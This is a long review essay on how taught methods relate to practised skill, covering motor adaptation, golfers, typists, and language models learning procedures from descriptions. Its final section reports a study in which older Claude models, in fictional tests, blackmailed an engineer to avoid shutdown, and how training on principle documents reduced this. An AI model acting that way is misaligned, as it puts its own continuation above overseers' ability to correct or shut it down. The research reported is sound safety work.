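Mazzoni and Krakauer attribute the overshoot to an automatic process that compares where the cursor goes with where the person aimed. When someone aims at the upper right to hit a target at the top, the brain predicts that the cursor will go to the upper right. The cursor hits the target, but the automatic process treats the 45° difference from the aim as an error and turns the next movement slightly further clockwise. It continues to do this even though each adjustment takes the cursor further from the target.

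Two of their findings support this. Over the first 24 movements, the instructed group adapted to the rotation at about the same rate as the group without advice, as it would if the instruction had no effect on the automatic process. But with so few people, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. The group without advice had also adapted significantly more by the end.

In a control test, the instructed group aimed at the neighbouring circle without any rotation. They switched to this strategy at once and switched back within one movement, so the errors that remained after the main experiment were not just a habit of aiming to one side.

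### A model with two kinds of error

Taylor and Ivry turned this explanation into a model in which the automatic process and the strategy respond to different errors. It is easiest to follow with all angles measured clockwise from the target. The aim is where the person means to point, and the correction is the extra turn that the automatic process adds. The rotation takes away 45°, so the distance by which the cursor overshoots the target is

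overshoot = aim + correction − 45.

The automatic process ignores the overshoot and responds to the gap between the aim and the cursor. This gap is 45 − correction, wherever the person aims. After each movement, the correction changes as follows:

next correction = *A* × correction + *B* × (45 − correction).

*A* is the proportion of the correction that lasts until the next movement, and *B* is the proportion of the gap that the process makes up each time. The strategy responds to the overshoot, which is the error that the person is trying to avoid:

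next aim = *E* × aim − *F* × overshoot.

*E* is the proportion of the aim that carries over, and *F* is how strongly the person adjusts it when the cursor misses.

In this example, nothing is forgotten, so *A* and *E* are both 1, while *B* is 0.2 and *F* is 0.4. On the first movement, the person aims at 45° and hits the target. The automatic process still detects a gap of 45° and corrects a fifth of it, so the second movement includes a correction of 9° and overshoots by 9°. On the third, the correction is 9 + 0.2 × 36 = 16.2°. The person has noticed the miss and reduced the aim to 45 − 0.4 × 9 = 41.4°, but the overshoot still grows to 12.6°. The table continues the calculation, with rounded figures.

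| Movement | Aim | Correction | Direction of the hand | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0° | 0.0° | 45.0° | 0.0° |
| 2 | 45.0° | 9.0° | 54.0° | 9.0° |
| 3 | 41.4° | 16.2° | 57.6° | 12.6° |
| 4 | 36.4° | 22.0° | 58.3° | 13.3° |
| 5 | 31.0° | 26.6° | 57.6° | 12.6° |
| 8 | 17.6° | 35.6° | 53.2° | 8.2° |
| 15 | 3.9° | 43.0° | 46.9° | 1.9° |

The overshoot grows at first because the correction increases faster than the aim decreases. It shrinks once the correction has slowed down and the aim is decreasing faster than the correction is increasing. If the person never changed the aim, the overshoot would equal the correction and keep rising towards 45°.

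Real learning is much slower than in the example. For people who could see the circles throughout, Taylor and Ivry estimated *B* at 0.012 and *F* at 0.023, close to the example's ratio. They estimated *A* at 0.991, so a little of the correction is lost after each movement. With these values, the correction levels off at about 26° instead of 45°, and the aim settles at about 19°.

### Longer training and missing markers

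Taylor and Ivry first considered a version of the model in which the aim stays fixed, which predicts that the overshoot will keep growing. To test this, they had 30 people each make 320 movements with the rotation, nearly four times as many as in Mazzoni and Krakauer's experiment. Participants slid a hidden hand across a table and saw the cursor only when the hand reached the ring, so they could not correct a movement midway. They had practised aiming 45° clockwise before the rotation was introduced. When they were told that aiming this way would cancel the rotation, their errors immediately dropped to a few degrees.

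The experiment also tested whether the overshoot depends on seeing the possible aiming points. For one group of ten, the circles marking these points stayed on the screen. For another, they disappeared as soon as the hand began to move. The third group saw only the target. Afterwards, Taylor and Ivry turned off the rotation, hid the cursor and told everyone to reach straight for the target. The remaining error, called the aftereffect, is an estimate of the automatic correction.

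| Aiming markers | Largest overshoot | Overshoot at the end | Aftereffect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always visible | 14.8° | 0.3° | 19.2° |
| Disappeared during the movement | 10.0° | 5.9° | 10.4° |
| Absent | 3.2° | 1.0° | 6.8° |

With the markers always visible, the overshoot peaked after about 64 movements and had disappeared by the end. Nobody's overshoot came close to 45°, so the version with a fixed aim was wrong.

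Taylor and Ivry explain the effect of the markers with a number, *K*, that represents how precisely the automatic process can track the aim. When *K* is 1, the process compares the cursor with the aim. When *K* is 0, it compares the cursor with the target, so it has nothing to correct if the strategy succeeds. They estimated *K* at 0.985 with visible markers, 0.409 with disappearing markers and 0.195 with no markers. They also considered whether the automatic process learns more slowly without markers, but then the aftereffect should also have worn off more slowly, and it did not.

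The evidence that people changed their aim is less direct, because Taylor and Ivry did not measure aim during training. Two of the ten people who always saw the markers changed direction abruptly, as if they had chosen a new place to aim, while the other eight changed gradually. In interviews afterwards, a few people said they had started aiming between the target and the marker, or straight at the target.

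Another possibility is that people began to treat the cursor as a tool to master, like a computer mouse, and stopped expecting it to follow the hand. If so, the automatic process should have stopped learning when the overshoot peaked, and the aftereffect should have been no larger than that peak. The aftereffect was reliably larger in two of the three groups, which favours the two-part model. But the model fit the groups' average errors only moderately, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.71.

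### How this differs from finding a shortcut

The children who began to count on from the larger number saved work, as did the adults who remembered sums they had once counted out. But the overshoot saves no steps and makes the result worse. It also doesn't come from forgetting the instruction, which is a single sentence that people were still trying to follow.

In Mazzoni and Krakauer's experiment, people appear to have kept aiming at the neighbouring circle even when the cursor was missing by more than 20°. If that aim is the taught method, they had not drifted from it. Someone who looked only at the direction of their hands would have concluded that they had stopped following the instruction.

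With longer training, the direction of the hand becomes misleading in the opposite way, because people can drift from the taught method and still move accurately. By the end, people who could see the markers were hitting the target by moving about 45° clockwise of it, as if they were following the instruction. But their aftereffect suggests that about 19° of this turn was automatic, which would leave an aim of only about 26° instead of the instructed 45°.

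The few people who reported a new aim had noticed the change, but Taylor and Ivry don't report what the others said, so some of those others may have adjusted their aim without realising it. The two-part model would work equally well either way, because it specifies how the aim changes but not whether the person is aware of it.

### Whether strategy and automatic correction compete

Mazzoni and Krakauer concluded that the automatic process works independently of the strategy. Albert and colleagues argue that in many experiments the two compete, because both respond to the same error, the cursor's distance from the target. A strategy that removes most of this error leaves less for the automatic process to learn from.

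The two views predict different amounts of automatic correction once learning has levelled off:

- independence: correction = *p* × rotation
- competition: correction = *p* × (rotation − strategy)

Here the strategy is the angle by which people deliberately aim to one side, and *p* depends on how quickly the automatic process learns and forgets. Suppose *p* is 0.7 and the rotation is 60°. On the independence view, the automatic correction is 42° wherever the person aims. On the competition view, it is 42° for someone who aims straight at the target but only 14° for someone who aims 40° to the side.

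Much of the evidence for competition comes from experiments with rotations of different sizes. In one by Neville and Cressman, the automatic correction was about 10° whether the rotation was 20°, 40° or 60°. If it were independent of aiming, it should have been three times as large for the 60° rotation as for the 20° one. People aimed about 9.5° further to the side for every extra 10° of rotation, which left almost the same amount for the automatic process to correct. Explaining the rotation in advance made people aim even further and reduced the automatic correction.

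Albert and colleagues then raised the rotation to 60° in four steps, which led people to rely less on strategy. This time the automatic correction grew with the rotation, from about 7° to 22°, as the competition model predicts.

The same model, however, fails to predict the overshoot in Mazzoni and Krakauer's experiment. An instructed aim of 45° cancels the rotation completely, so the predicted correction is *p* × (45 − 45) = 0. Albert and colleagues accept this and suggest that when two circles matter to the person, the automatic process responds to the cursor's distance from both. At first the cursor is on the target, so only its distance from the aiming circle drives adaptation. As the overshoot grows, so does the distance from the target, which drives adaptation in the opposite direction. This would explain why the instructed group began adapting as fast as the group without advice but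 ended up adapting less.

Both accounts predict little overshoot when there is no visible point to aim at. Pure competition amounts to setting Taylor and Ivry's *K* to 0, and their estimate without markers was only 0.195. But competition doesn't explain why the group without markers still had an aftereffect of 6.8°, and Albert and colleagues acknowledge that other errors may also drive the automatic process.

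Measurement is a further difficulty. Researchers often measure the automatic part by telling people to stop aiming, and count the rest of the turn as strategy. Any error that makes one part look larger makes the other look smaller, which could be mistaken for competition. Albert and colleagues repeated their analysis using the total turn in place of the calculated strategy and got almost the same predictions. But ‘t Hart, Taqvi and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of Implicit and Explicit Adaptation Do Not Linearly Add*, found that separate measures of the two parts do not add up to the total, and recommend measuring both directly. The estimate of a 26° aim in Taylor and Ivry's experiment is therefore uncertain too, since it comes from subtracting one part from the total.

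### Computed and remembered aims

A person can work out where to aim each time by mentally rotating the aim away from the target, or can remember an aim that worked before. With practice, memory may replace calculation, as it does in letter arithmetic. Wang and Taylor (*Where you aim*, 2026) ran three experiments with 164 people to test whether this change affects the automatic correction.

In the first two experiments, one group faced a 45° rotation at every target, which encouraged them to compute their aim. The other group faced it at only one target, so they could simply remember where to aim. Response times suggest that the groups did use these different methods. By the end of the second experiment, the computing group took 0.88 seconds to start moving towards the target both groups shared, compared with 0.49 seconds for the remembering group.

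In the first experiment, the automatic correction at that target was similar for both groups, at 16.4° for computing and 17.1° for remembering. In the second, which had only 40 people, it was 11.4° and 15.5°, a difference that could be due to chance but is too large to dismiss. In both experiments, the computing group's correction also spread further to neighbouring directions. Wang and Taylor suspected that this was because people aim less consistently when they compute the direction, so the automatic process learns over a wider range of directions.

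In their third experiment, they therefore showed the cursor only when people reached in one instructed direction, and moved it along a preset path that did not depend on the hand. The difference in spread disappeared, and the corrections were again similar, at 7.2° and 8.1°. Wang and Taylor conclude that the automatic process depends on where people aim but not on how they arrived at the aim. If so, someone who learns the instructed aim by heart should overshoot as much as someone who works it out each time.

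Wang and Taylor regard their results as consistent with independence, but they don't rule out competition, because in the competition model the correction depends on how far to the side people aim, and both groups were aiming to offset the same 45° rotation. A stronger test would have people aim by different amounts against the same rotation, with and without a visible marker, and record each aim separately from the movement.

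## Golfers and typists describing what they do

Experienced golfers can describe at length how to putt, but they write less than beginners about a putt they have just made. Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr reported this in 2001, in a study reprinted in Beilock's dissertation, *When Performance Fails* (2003). They asked people to describe the steps in a typical putt, which gives a stated method, and to describe the last putt they had taken, which should be closer to the executed method.

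In the first experiment, members of a university golf team listed an average of 8.4 steps for a typical putt but 5.6 for their last one. Undergraduates new to golf listed more steps for their last putt (7.7) than for a typical one (5.6), as did athletes from other sports who were also new to golf (6.8 and 6.3).

The second experiment had 72 students. Half had played golf for their high school for at least two years, and half had never played. They putted on an indoor green from nine spots, each 1.2 to 1.5 metres from a square of red tape where the ball was supposed to stop. After 20 putts, and again after 30 more, they wrote down the steps in a typical putt. After another 20 putts, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to describe the putt they had just taken. They then took ten more, and just before the last one the researchers told them to pay close attention because they would have to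 describe it.

Half the people in each group used an ordinary putter. The others used one with an S-shaped shaft and oddly placed weights, which forced experienced golfers to change their usual stroke. The table gives the average number of steps in people's second description of a typical putt.

| Group | Typical putt | Last putt, unexpected question | Last putt, told in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
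| Novices, ordinary putter | 6.7 | 9.3 | 9.8 |
| Novices, odd putter | 6.7 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| Experienced, ordinary putter | 8.8 | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| Experienced, odd putter | 10.3 | 11.9 | 11.8 |

Beilock and Carr call the experienced golfers' poor recall "expertise-induced amnesia". They attribute it to proceduralization, in which a practised stroke needs little attention and so leaves little memory. Using the odd putter made experienced golfers attend to the stroke again. They putted less accurately but remembered more of what they had done than anyone else. The putter made little difference to novices, who were presumably attending to every step anyway.

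The first experiment also suggests that being able to describe a putt matters most at the start. In the first series of putts, undergraduates who gave longer descriptions of a typical putt tended to get the ball closer to the target (a correlation of 0.52). After 60 to 70 putts, this relationship had disappeared.

### Steps that golfers may have skipped

A short description may have causes other than forgetting. Most of the steps people listed concerned either assessment (judging and planning the putt) or mechanics (such as the grip and the swing). Among experienced golfers with the ordinary putter, assessment steps fell from 3.5 for a typical putt to 2.1 for the last one. Mechanics steps barely changed, from 5.3 to 4.9.

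By then these golfers had putted about eight times from each of the nine spots. They may have described less assessment because they no longer needed to do as much, in which case their shorter descriptions were accurate. In the first experiment, where every putt was from the same spot, the golf team's assessment steps fell even further, from 3.7 to 1.4.

The comparison with novices is better evidence of poor recall. Novices using the ordinary putter listed an average of 7.3 mechanics steps for their last putt. Experienced golfers listed fewer, though they must also have gripped and swung the club. They recalled more when they knew in advance that they would have to describe the putt, but still less than novices did.

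### How to putt and how someone putted

An expert golfer who gives the textbook method when someone asks how she putts may have taken the question as a request for advice, as the driver did when her son asked how to change gear. Her answer can then differ from how she putts without being a mistake. The same ambiguity affects a language model's account of how it added two numbers.

Beilock and Carr asked the same people both questions, which helps with this problem. With the ordinary putter, experienced golfers gave longer answers to the general question and novices gave longer answers to the specific one. So a researcher can't use one answer in place of the other.

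People were asked to describe their last putt "in enough detail so that your friend could perform the same putt", which also invited advice. Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson object in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting* that this calls for an explanation instead of a report of what people were thinking. They add that golfers may have selected what to mention, filled gaps from their general knowledge of golf, or forgotten details before they started writing.

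Filling gaps from general knowledge would tend to make the two descriptions more alike, so it doesn't easily explain why they differed. Experienced golfers probably weren't just tired of writing about putting, because those with the odd putter answered the same questions in the same order and wrote more. Selection is harder to rule out, since an experienced golfer might leave out the grip, thinking that a friend doesn't need to hear about it.

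Beilock and Carr measured where the ball stopped but did not record the stroke, so they could not tell whether golfers' general descriptions of putting or their descriptions of one putt were closer to it. They also didn't know what the experienced golfers' first coaches had taught them. The experiments therefore show that the two kinds of description can differ, but not that these golfers had drifted from a taught method.

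Arsal and colleagues asked 52 golfers to think aloud while putting. They moved the ball to a new spot after every two putts so that golfers had a reason to assess the putt again. The more skilled golfers voiced more thoughts than the less skilled ones, and the groups did not differ reliably in how often they mentioned mechanics. This counts against the idea that skilled golfers putt with almost no thought. However, the less skilled group had played for nearly six years on average, so the study did not compare experts with beginners. Thinking aloud also reveals only the steps people have in mind, and a compiled procedure may include others.

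The findings also bear on the dispute over whether experts still follow rules. Some philosophers and psychologists take expertise-induced amnesia as evidence that skilled action is automatic and does not involve higher mental processes, a view close to Dreyfus's. Bermúdez argues in *Automaticity, control, and the perils of distraction* that the evidence rules out only some versions of the opposing view, that intentions guide even bodily skills.

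### Typists who can't place the letters

People can type well without being able to say where many of the keys are. Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard*, asked skilled typists to write the letters in their places on a blank keyboard. The typists averaged 72 words a minute with 94% accuracy, but they placed only 57% of the letters correctly, or about 15 of the 26. According to The Dish's *Keyboard Consciousness* (2013), a blog post about the study, they had 80 seconds to do this, which is long enough to type almost 100 words at their average speed.

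The time limit and the blank keyboard may have made the task unnecessarily hard. When Snyder and colleagues asked about one key location at a time, accuracy rose to 79%, still well below the typists' accuracy when typing. A third experiment tested whether the typists could recognise the right locations, and their knowledge was again incomplete and inaccurate.

Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013) reports that novice typists don't appear to learn the key locations. If so, skilled typists have little to forget, which counts against the explanation that they memorised the layout as learners and forgot it once typing became automatic. Testing only skilled typists couldn't have ruled that explanation out.

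This is plausible because a beginner doesn't need to remember where a key is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ready, Set, Type! Touch Typists Are Faster, But Not By Much* points out that everyone starts by looking for the keys. A beginner can find the R by sight each time, and practice can then link the letter to a finger movement. On this account, typing differs from dialling Mary's number, where the caller first has to hold the digits in mind.

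Typists seem to know some of the layout as facts, since they placed more than half the letters correctly. They may have learned some locations deliberately, or worked them out by imagining themselves typing. The study tested only where the keys are. A touch-typing course also teaches which finger to use for each key, and a typist might remember this even if she can't draw the keyboard.

Typists can also find out where keys are by using them. In *Do you know where your fingers have been?*, Liu, Crump and Logan (2010) asked typists to judge the direction from one letter to another. Those who typed the two letters first were faster and more accurate than those who only imagined the keyboard. People may therefore answer correctly about a skill by watching themselves perform it rather than by recalling a stored description.

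### Whether the stated method survives

Once a skill is automatic, a person may still be able to state a general method for it, may have forgotten the method, or may never have had one to state.

Among the golfers, the method survived as a general prescription. Experienced golfers described a typical putt in more detail than novices did, which fits John Anderson's view that compiling a fact into a procedure does not erase the fact. But their descriptions may not have matched what they first learned. Years of coaching could have added to the original instructions or replaced them, and Beilock and Carr had no record of those instructions to compare with the descriptions.

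Forgetting a method is harder to establish, because a researcher has to show that the person could once state it. Expertise-induced amnesia is not an example of this, since the golfers failed to recall one particular putt, not how to putt. The people who forgot many of the sports examples they had memorised are a closer case, but they had not memorised a stated procedure.

Typists probably never learned a description of much of the keyboard layout. A researcher who tested them only after years of practice could not distinguish this from forgetting. Researchers would have to ask learners to describe the method at the beginning and again later, which none of these golf and typing experiments did with people who became experts.

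The distinction matters for claims of drift because a person's explanation can stay the same only if they had one to begin with and still have it. A typist who can't say where the R key is may have changed how she types or may always have typed that way, and her inability to say is not evidence for either.

### When describing a skill disrupts it

Asking people to describe their method may also change how well they perform. Flegal and Anderson (Michael, not the John Anderson who developed ACT) tested this with 80 golfers in *Overthinking skilled motor performance* (2008). The golfers practised an unfamiliar putt until they made it three times in a row. Half then spent five minutes writing down every detail they could remember of how they had done it, while the others rated words unrelated to golf. Everyone then tried to make the putt three times in a row again.

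Among the more skilled golfers, those who had described their putting needed twice as many putts as those who had rated words. This brought them down to the level of the less skilled golfers. Writing a description had no measurable effect on the less skilled golfers, though it may have helped them slightly. The more skilled golfers had played for almost nine years and the less skilled for about six, so neither group was new to golf.

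Flegal and Anderson suggest that recalling a skill in words might temporarily suppress the memory system that supports procedures, break a compiled procedure back down into separate steps, or leave people paying too much attention to the parts they have just described. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show whether anyone changed their method, because the researchers recorded only how many putts people needed.

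Flegal and Anderson suggest that instructors who often explain a skill could get worse at it. But they did not test instructors, and a loss after five minutes of writing is weak evidence for a lasting decline.

Later experiments have given less consistent results. In *Novice motor performance*, Chauvel, Maquestiaux and colleagues (2012) taught 80 people who had never played golf to putt. Half began close to the hole and moved back, so they made few errors and had little reason to test ideas about technique. The other half began far away and moved closer, and made many more errors. After 160 putts, some people in each group spent three minutes describing what they had done, while the rest did word puzzles. Everyone then took 40 putts from a new distance of 125 centimetres.

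Describing the skill had no reliable effect on people who had learned with few errors. If describing a skill mainly disrupted procedural knowledge, it should have harmed these people most, because they would rely on such knowledge more. In the group that made many errors, people who did puzzles improved from 24.8 successful putts to 30.5 when they moved to a new distance closer to the hole, while those who wrote descriptions improved only from 26.3 to 28.8. Chauvel and colleagues suggest that writing distorted the facts these people were using to putt.

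That result is fragile. The people who wrote descriptions happened to be putting slightly better beforehand, which left them less room to improve. When the researchers compared each person's final score with the score predicted from their earlier putts, the harm from writing in the high-error group fell just short of statistical significance and did not differ reliably between the two ways of learning.

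Rhoads (2019), in *Distinguishing the effects of verbalizing a skill on performance and learning*, found no effect of describing a skill on novices or skilled people, whether they were tested immediately or later. Rhoads suggests that these participants may have had too little declarative knowledge for a description to interfere with. That could reconcile the results, but testing it would require researchers to measure this knowledge in advance and predict who would be harmed.

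The form of the question may matter too. Arsal and colleagues cite a review which found that people perform differently when asked to explain what they are doing, but are no less accurate when asked only to voice their thoughts. A researcher who tracks how people describe their method as they practise could therefore add a second group who do the same practice but describe their method only at the end. If the two groups perform differently, the repeated questions may have affected the skill.

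## Language models trained on descriptions of programs and grammars

A programming manual may contain the code for sorting a list but no worked example. A model trained on such a manual might learn to recite the code without learning to sort a list.

*Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) tested this with programs that no model could already have been trained on. ("Backprop" is short for backpropagation, the calculation that determines how training adjusts each weight.) The researchers generated 1,000 small programs from arithmetic operations, loops and conditions, and gave them invented names. One of them, Blaankle, adds its input to itself, takes the absolute value of the result (which removes any minus sign), and multiplies by 1. Given −3, it computes −6, then 6, and returns 6.

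### Two losses and two curricula

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that gets larger as the model assigns a lower probability to the training text. Cook and colleagues use two:

- declarative loss = −log *p*(instruction | pointer)
- execution loss = −log *p*(solution | pointer, input)

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the text before the bar, given what comes after it. The pointer is a request that identifies the program without including its code, such as "Write the Blaankle function". With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.3.

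Reducing the declarative loss makes the model more likely to reproduce Blaankle's code. But this loss includes no inputs or answers, so reducing it doesn't directly train the model to answer 6 when the input is −3. Reducing the execution loss does, but that requires worked examples.

The main experiment used 100 "demonstrated" programs, each with its code and 30 worked examples, and 100 "described" programs with code only. The researchers combined these materials in two curricula and tested the models on the described programs.

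| Curriculum | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Code and examples for the demonstrated programs | Code for the described programs |
| Retroactive | Code for all 200 programs | Examples for the demonstrated programs |

Suppose Blaankle is one of the described programs. In the proactive curriculum, the model first learns from other programs how code relates to answers. It then trains on Blaankle's code five times, without seeing any inputs or outputs. In the test, it gets a word problem that asks for the Blaankle of −3, without the code in the prompt. The model may write out that −3 + −3 = −6 and that the absolute value is 6, or it may answer "6" immediately.

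### What the models could execute

Before training, every model scored zero on the invented programs. Training only on the code or only on the demonstrated programs brought little or no improvement. After both stages of the proactive curriculum, Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, gave the right answer 37% of the time on average. Models were more reliable when they had the code in the prompt.

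A single description of a program could replace up to 100 worked examples of it. But this comparison leaves out the first stage of training, which used 3,000 worked examples of other programs for both groups of models. Using descriptions is therefore only worthwhile for someone who wants to teach a model many new programs.

The order of the stages is not crucial. When Cook and colleagues mixed all the material into one stage and repeated the code of the described programs often enough, a smaller model did almost as well. They suggest that two stages are more efficient because a model gains little from code until it has learned how code relates to answers. Ordinary training text also mixes descriptions with demonstrations, so something similar might happen when models train on it.

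In the retroactive curriculum, models that learned from supplied solutions began by memorising them. Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own solutions and is rewarded for right answers, led to success on the described programs much sooner.

The models also learned better from code than from prose, though the difference was smaller for larger models. Cook and colleagues suggest this is because prose is wordier and more ambiguous, or because earlier training had made the models better at reasoning from code. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the prose versions, and its version of Blaankle also doesn't teach quite the same steps as the code. It says to double the input and take the absolute value, leaving out the pointless multiplication by 1.

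Models were more accurate when they wrote out intermediate steps, but they could sometimes give the right answer directly. They could also combine two programs they had learned separately, for example by applying Snurg and then Zibble to carry out a program called Blorp. Only GPT-4o could combine programs without writing out the steps.

The method also worked for invented grammars. Each grammar specified word order, such as whether the verb comes first and whether adjectives follow nouns. The models saw example sentences for 100 grammars and only the rules for another 100. After either stage of training alone, their sentences fitted the described grammars about as often as random strings of words did. After both stages, their sentences fitted far more often, even though the models didn't write out any steps.

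### Descriptions and skewed examples

Worked examples can teach a model to handle common cases without teaching it the general procedure. A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns A into D. A shift of 13 is especially common on the web. Cook and colleagues invented three variations on well-known ciphers and trained GPT-4o either on code that implements them or on examples in which some shifts were much more common than others.

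The model trained on examples did worse when the shift changed, while the model trained on code was more consistent. Training on both worked best. Similarly, people who had memorised the sums they practised in letter arithmetic had to go back to counting when they met new ones.

Even so, both models were more accurate with very small and very large shifts, which Cook and colleagues attribute to the new letter being close to the old one in the alphabet. A computer running the code would handle every shift equally well, but a person counting through the alphabet might not. The pattern therefore doesn't show whether the models were following the code imperfectly or using another method.

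### Whether the models follow the described steps

Cook and colleagues scored answers and did not examine what happened inside the networks. Their results therefore show that descriptions can help a model get the right output, but not that the model follows the described steps. The Blaankle of −3 is 6 whether the model doubles the number and then removes the minus sign, as the code specifies, or does these steps in reverse order. Both methods give the same answer for every number, so testing the answers could not distinguish them. A researcher would have to check whether the network represents −6 as an intermediate step, and whether changing that value changes the answer.

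Written steps are better evidence because the models were more accurate with them, but the steps can also be an incomplete record. The models were trained on explanations that GPT-4o wrote with the correct answers already available.

The experiment also didn't test whether a model's explanation of an answer matched the method it had used. The declarative loss trains the model to reproduce Blaankle's code, so if asked how it got 6, the model might well recite the code whether or not it had used those steps.

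This is also not an example of drift, because the models could not execute the described programs at the start. A test for drift would have to start with a model that already follows Blaankle's steps and then train it on many more Blaankle problems.

### Whether training on text can compile a procedure

Chen and Qu (2026), in *InvestPhilBench*, are much more pessimistic. Citing John Anderson's theory, they argue that models trained on text cannot reliably learn procedures, because compiling facts into a procedure requires actively applying them, and training on text provides no such practice.

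One benchmark tests whether models know how famous investors make decisions. In its account of Warren Buffett's method, the first step is to ask whether he understands the company's business. He has said that he doesn't understand pharmaceuticals, so a model applying his method to a drug company should reject it at once. If the model goes on to discuss the share price, it has skipped the first step.

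In a preliminary test, the best models scored high overall but lower on individual steps. They scored about 0.77 out of 1 for reconstructing an investor's procedure and 0.57 to 0.62 for applying one to a new situation. Chen and Qu did not train any models, so these scores can't show that training on text was the cause.

The results for invented programs contradict the strong form of their claim. In the proactive curriculum, models learned to execute some programs by predicting text, without applying those programs during training. Human knowledge compilation depends on using an instruction, so this is closer to the direct conversion of facts into rules that Anderson removed from his theory. It still holds that descriptions achieve little unless the model also learns from examples of procedures being carried out, though those examples can also be text and can come from other procedures.

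*RuleForge* (2026) gives some support to the weaker claim. Its models learned first to recognise visual rules, then to write programs for scenes that obey them. After training on recognition alone, they wrote almost no successful programs for new combinations of rules. After training on scene programs, four models succeeded 10% to 25% of the time. But the models had no training in writing such programs before the first test, so they may have lacked the programming skill rather than the ability to apply a rule.

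### Losing track of steps in a prompt

Models can fail to carry out a procedure even when it is in front of them. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 models lists of arithmetic steps and two starting numbers. In one list, the steps are:

- *S*₃ = *S*₁ + *S*₂
- *S*₄ = *S*₃ − *S*₂
- *S*₅ = *S*₄ / *S*₂
- *S*₆ = *S*₅ × *S*₃
- *S*₇ = *S*₆ − *S*₄

If *S*₁ is 6 and *S*₂ is 2, the results are 8, 6, 3, 24 and 18. The last step uses a number from three steps earlier, so the model has to keep track of more than the latest result.

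Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. Ten of the models usually showed their steps, so the researchers could check them. These models got through 89% of the steps before their first mistake on the shortest lists, but only 28% on the longest. Accuracy also fell when steps referred to results from further back.

If every step carries a small risk of error, accuracy will fall as the number of steps grows. A model that got each step right 98% of the time would complete 5 steps without error 90% of the time, but 95 steps 15% of the time. Falling accuracy alone therefore does not show that a model has stopped following the procedure. The types of error are more informative. Skipped steps and wrong or swapped numbers rose from 22.5% of first errors on the shortest lists to 36.3% on the longest, although arithmetic slips remained the most common type. Models also failed more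 often to give an answer in the required format, which lowers the score without showing that they got a step wrong.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model followed the list either. Seven of the ten models got the right answer despite an incorrect step in 12% to 20% of cases. This can happen if no later step uses the incorrect result. A model could also take a shortcut. In the list above, *S*₄ always equals *S*₁, because the second step subtracts the number the first step added.

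Panda and colleagues did not test commercial frontier models, so their figures may not apply to the strongest current systems. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports a similar failure in Llama-3.1-70B, another older open model. The researchers asked it whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive, and told it to scan from left to right and change its answer to "false" if it found a counterexample. The instruction helped with short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on longer ones.

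Stronger models also have trouble acting on rules they can identify. In *ICLWorld* (2026), AI agents had to follow a rule while operating a computer or a robot. Before acting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 97% to 98% of multiple-choice questions about the rule. Yet across the tasks, agents identified the rule but failed to carry it out in 53% to 69% of cases. An agent may therefore pick the right description of a rule and still not follow it, even without any practice that could have caused drift.

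### Written procedures turned into worked solutions

A smaller model may benefit more from seeing what a procedure produces than from reading the procedure. *From Execution to Capability* (2026) describes an experiment with two Qwen models on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems. The researchers compared the smaller model's successful and failed attempts, then had another model write general procedures for avoiding its mistakes, such as mismatched tables of numbers.

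The larger model, which has 27 billion weights, solved 15% of 80 problems without these procedures in the prompt and 21% with them. The smaller model, which has 9 billion, solved 9% either way. The researchers then had the larger model write solutions with the procedures in its prompt, and fine-tuned the smaller model on the problems and the finished code, leaving out the procedures. After this training, the smaller model solved 20% of the problems. A comparison model, fine-tuned on solutions that the larger model had written without the procedures, solved 14%.

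The evidence for a general improvement is weak. The researchers had used 50 of the problems while developing the procedures or choosing between versions of the training. On the 30 they had kept back, the original model solved one problem, the comparison model two and the fine-tuned model three. But the fine-tuned model got slightly fewer of the individual parts of these problems right than the original did.

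Putting the procedures back in the prompt made the fine-tuned model perform worse. The researchers suggest that the model had already compiled the procedures, so the text was redundant or disruptive, but they acknowledge that their results don't prove it. If they are right, the model picked up habits from the solutions without training on the instructions behind them. It might then be unable to state those instructions, like a typist who never learned a description of the keyboard, but the experiment did not test whether it could.

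### Training on documents about principles

Anthropic has used descriptions to change how its Claude models behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, and on stories of AIs that behave well. They then fine-tuned the models on general conversations and tested them in fictional situations, including one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

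With a large set of documents and stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. This is evidence that descriptions can influence behaviour, but not that a model can execute an algorithm from a description, because a principle such as honesty is not a list of steps. As with the invented programs, the models also learned from examples of other behaviour, here the general conversations.

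Demonstrations worked better when they included reasons. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas was as effective with far less text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader set of tests.

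Kutasov and colleagues considered whether a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. They found that models which recalled it better also tended to blackmail less, and concluded that the models had absorbed some of its content. But some models were trained on more text than others, and more training could improve both recall and behaviour without one causing the other. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so a model's description of Claude's principles may differ from the principles it states as its own.

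In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inside of its models, warns that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His warning applies to more than training on documents, and it is consistent with the May results, in which training on situations close to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

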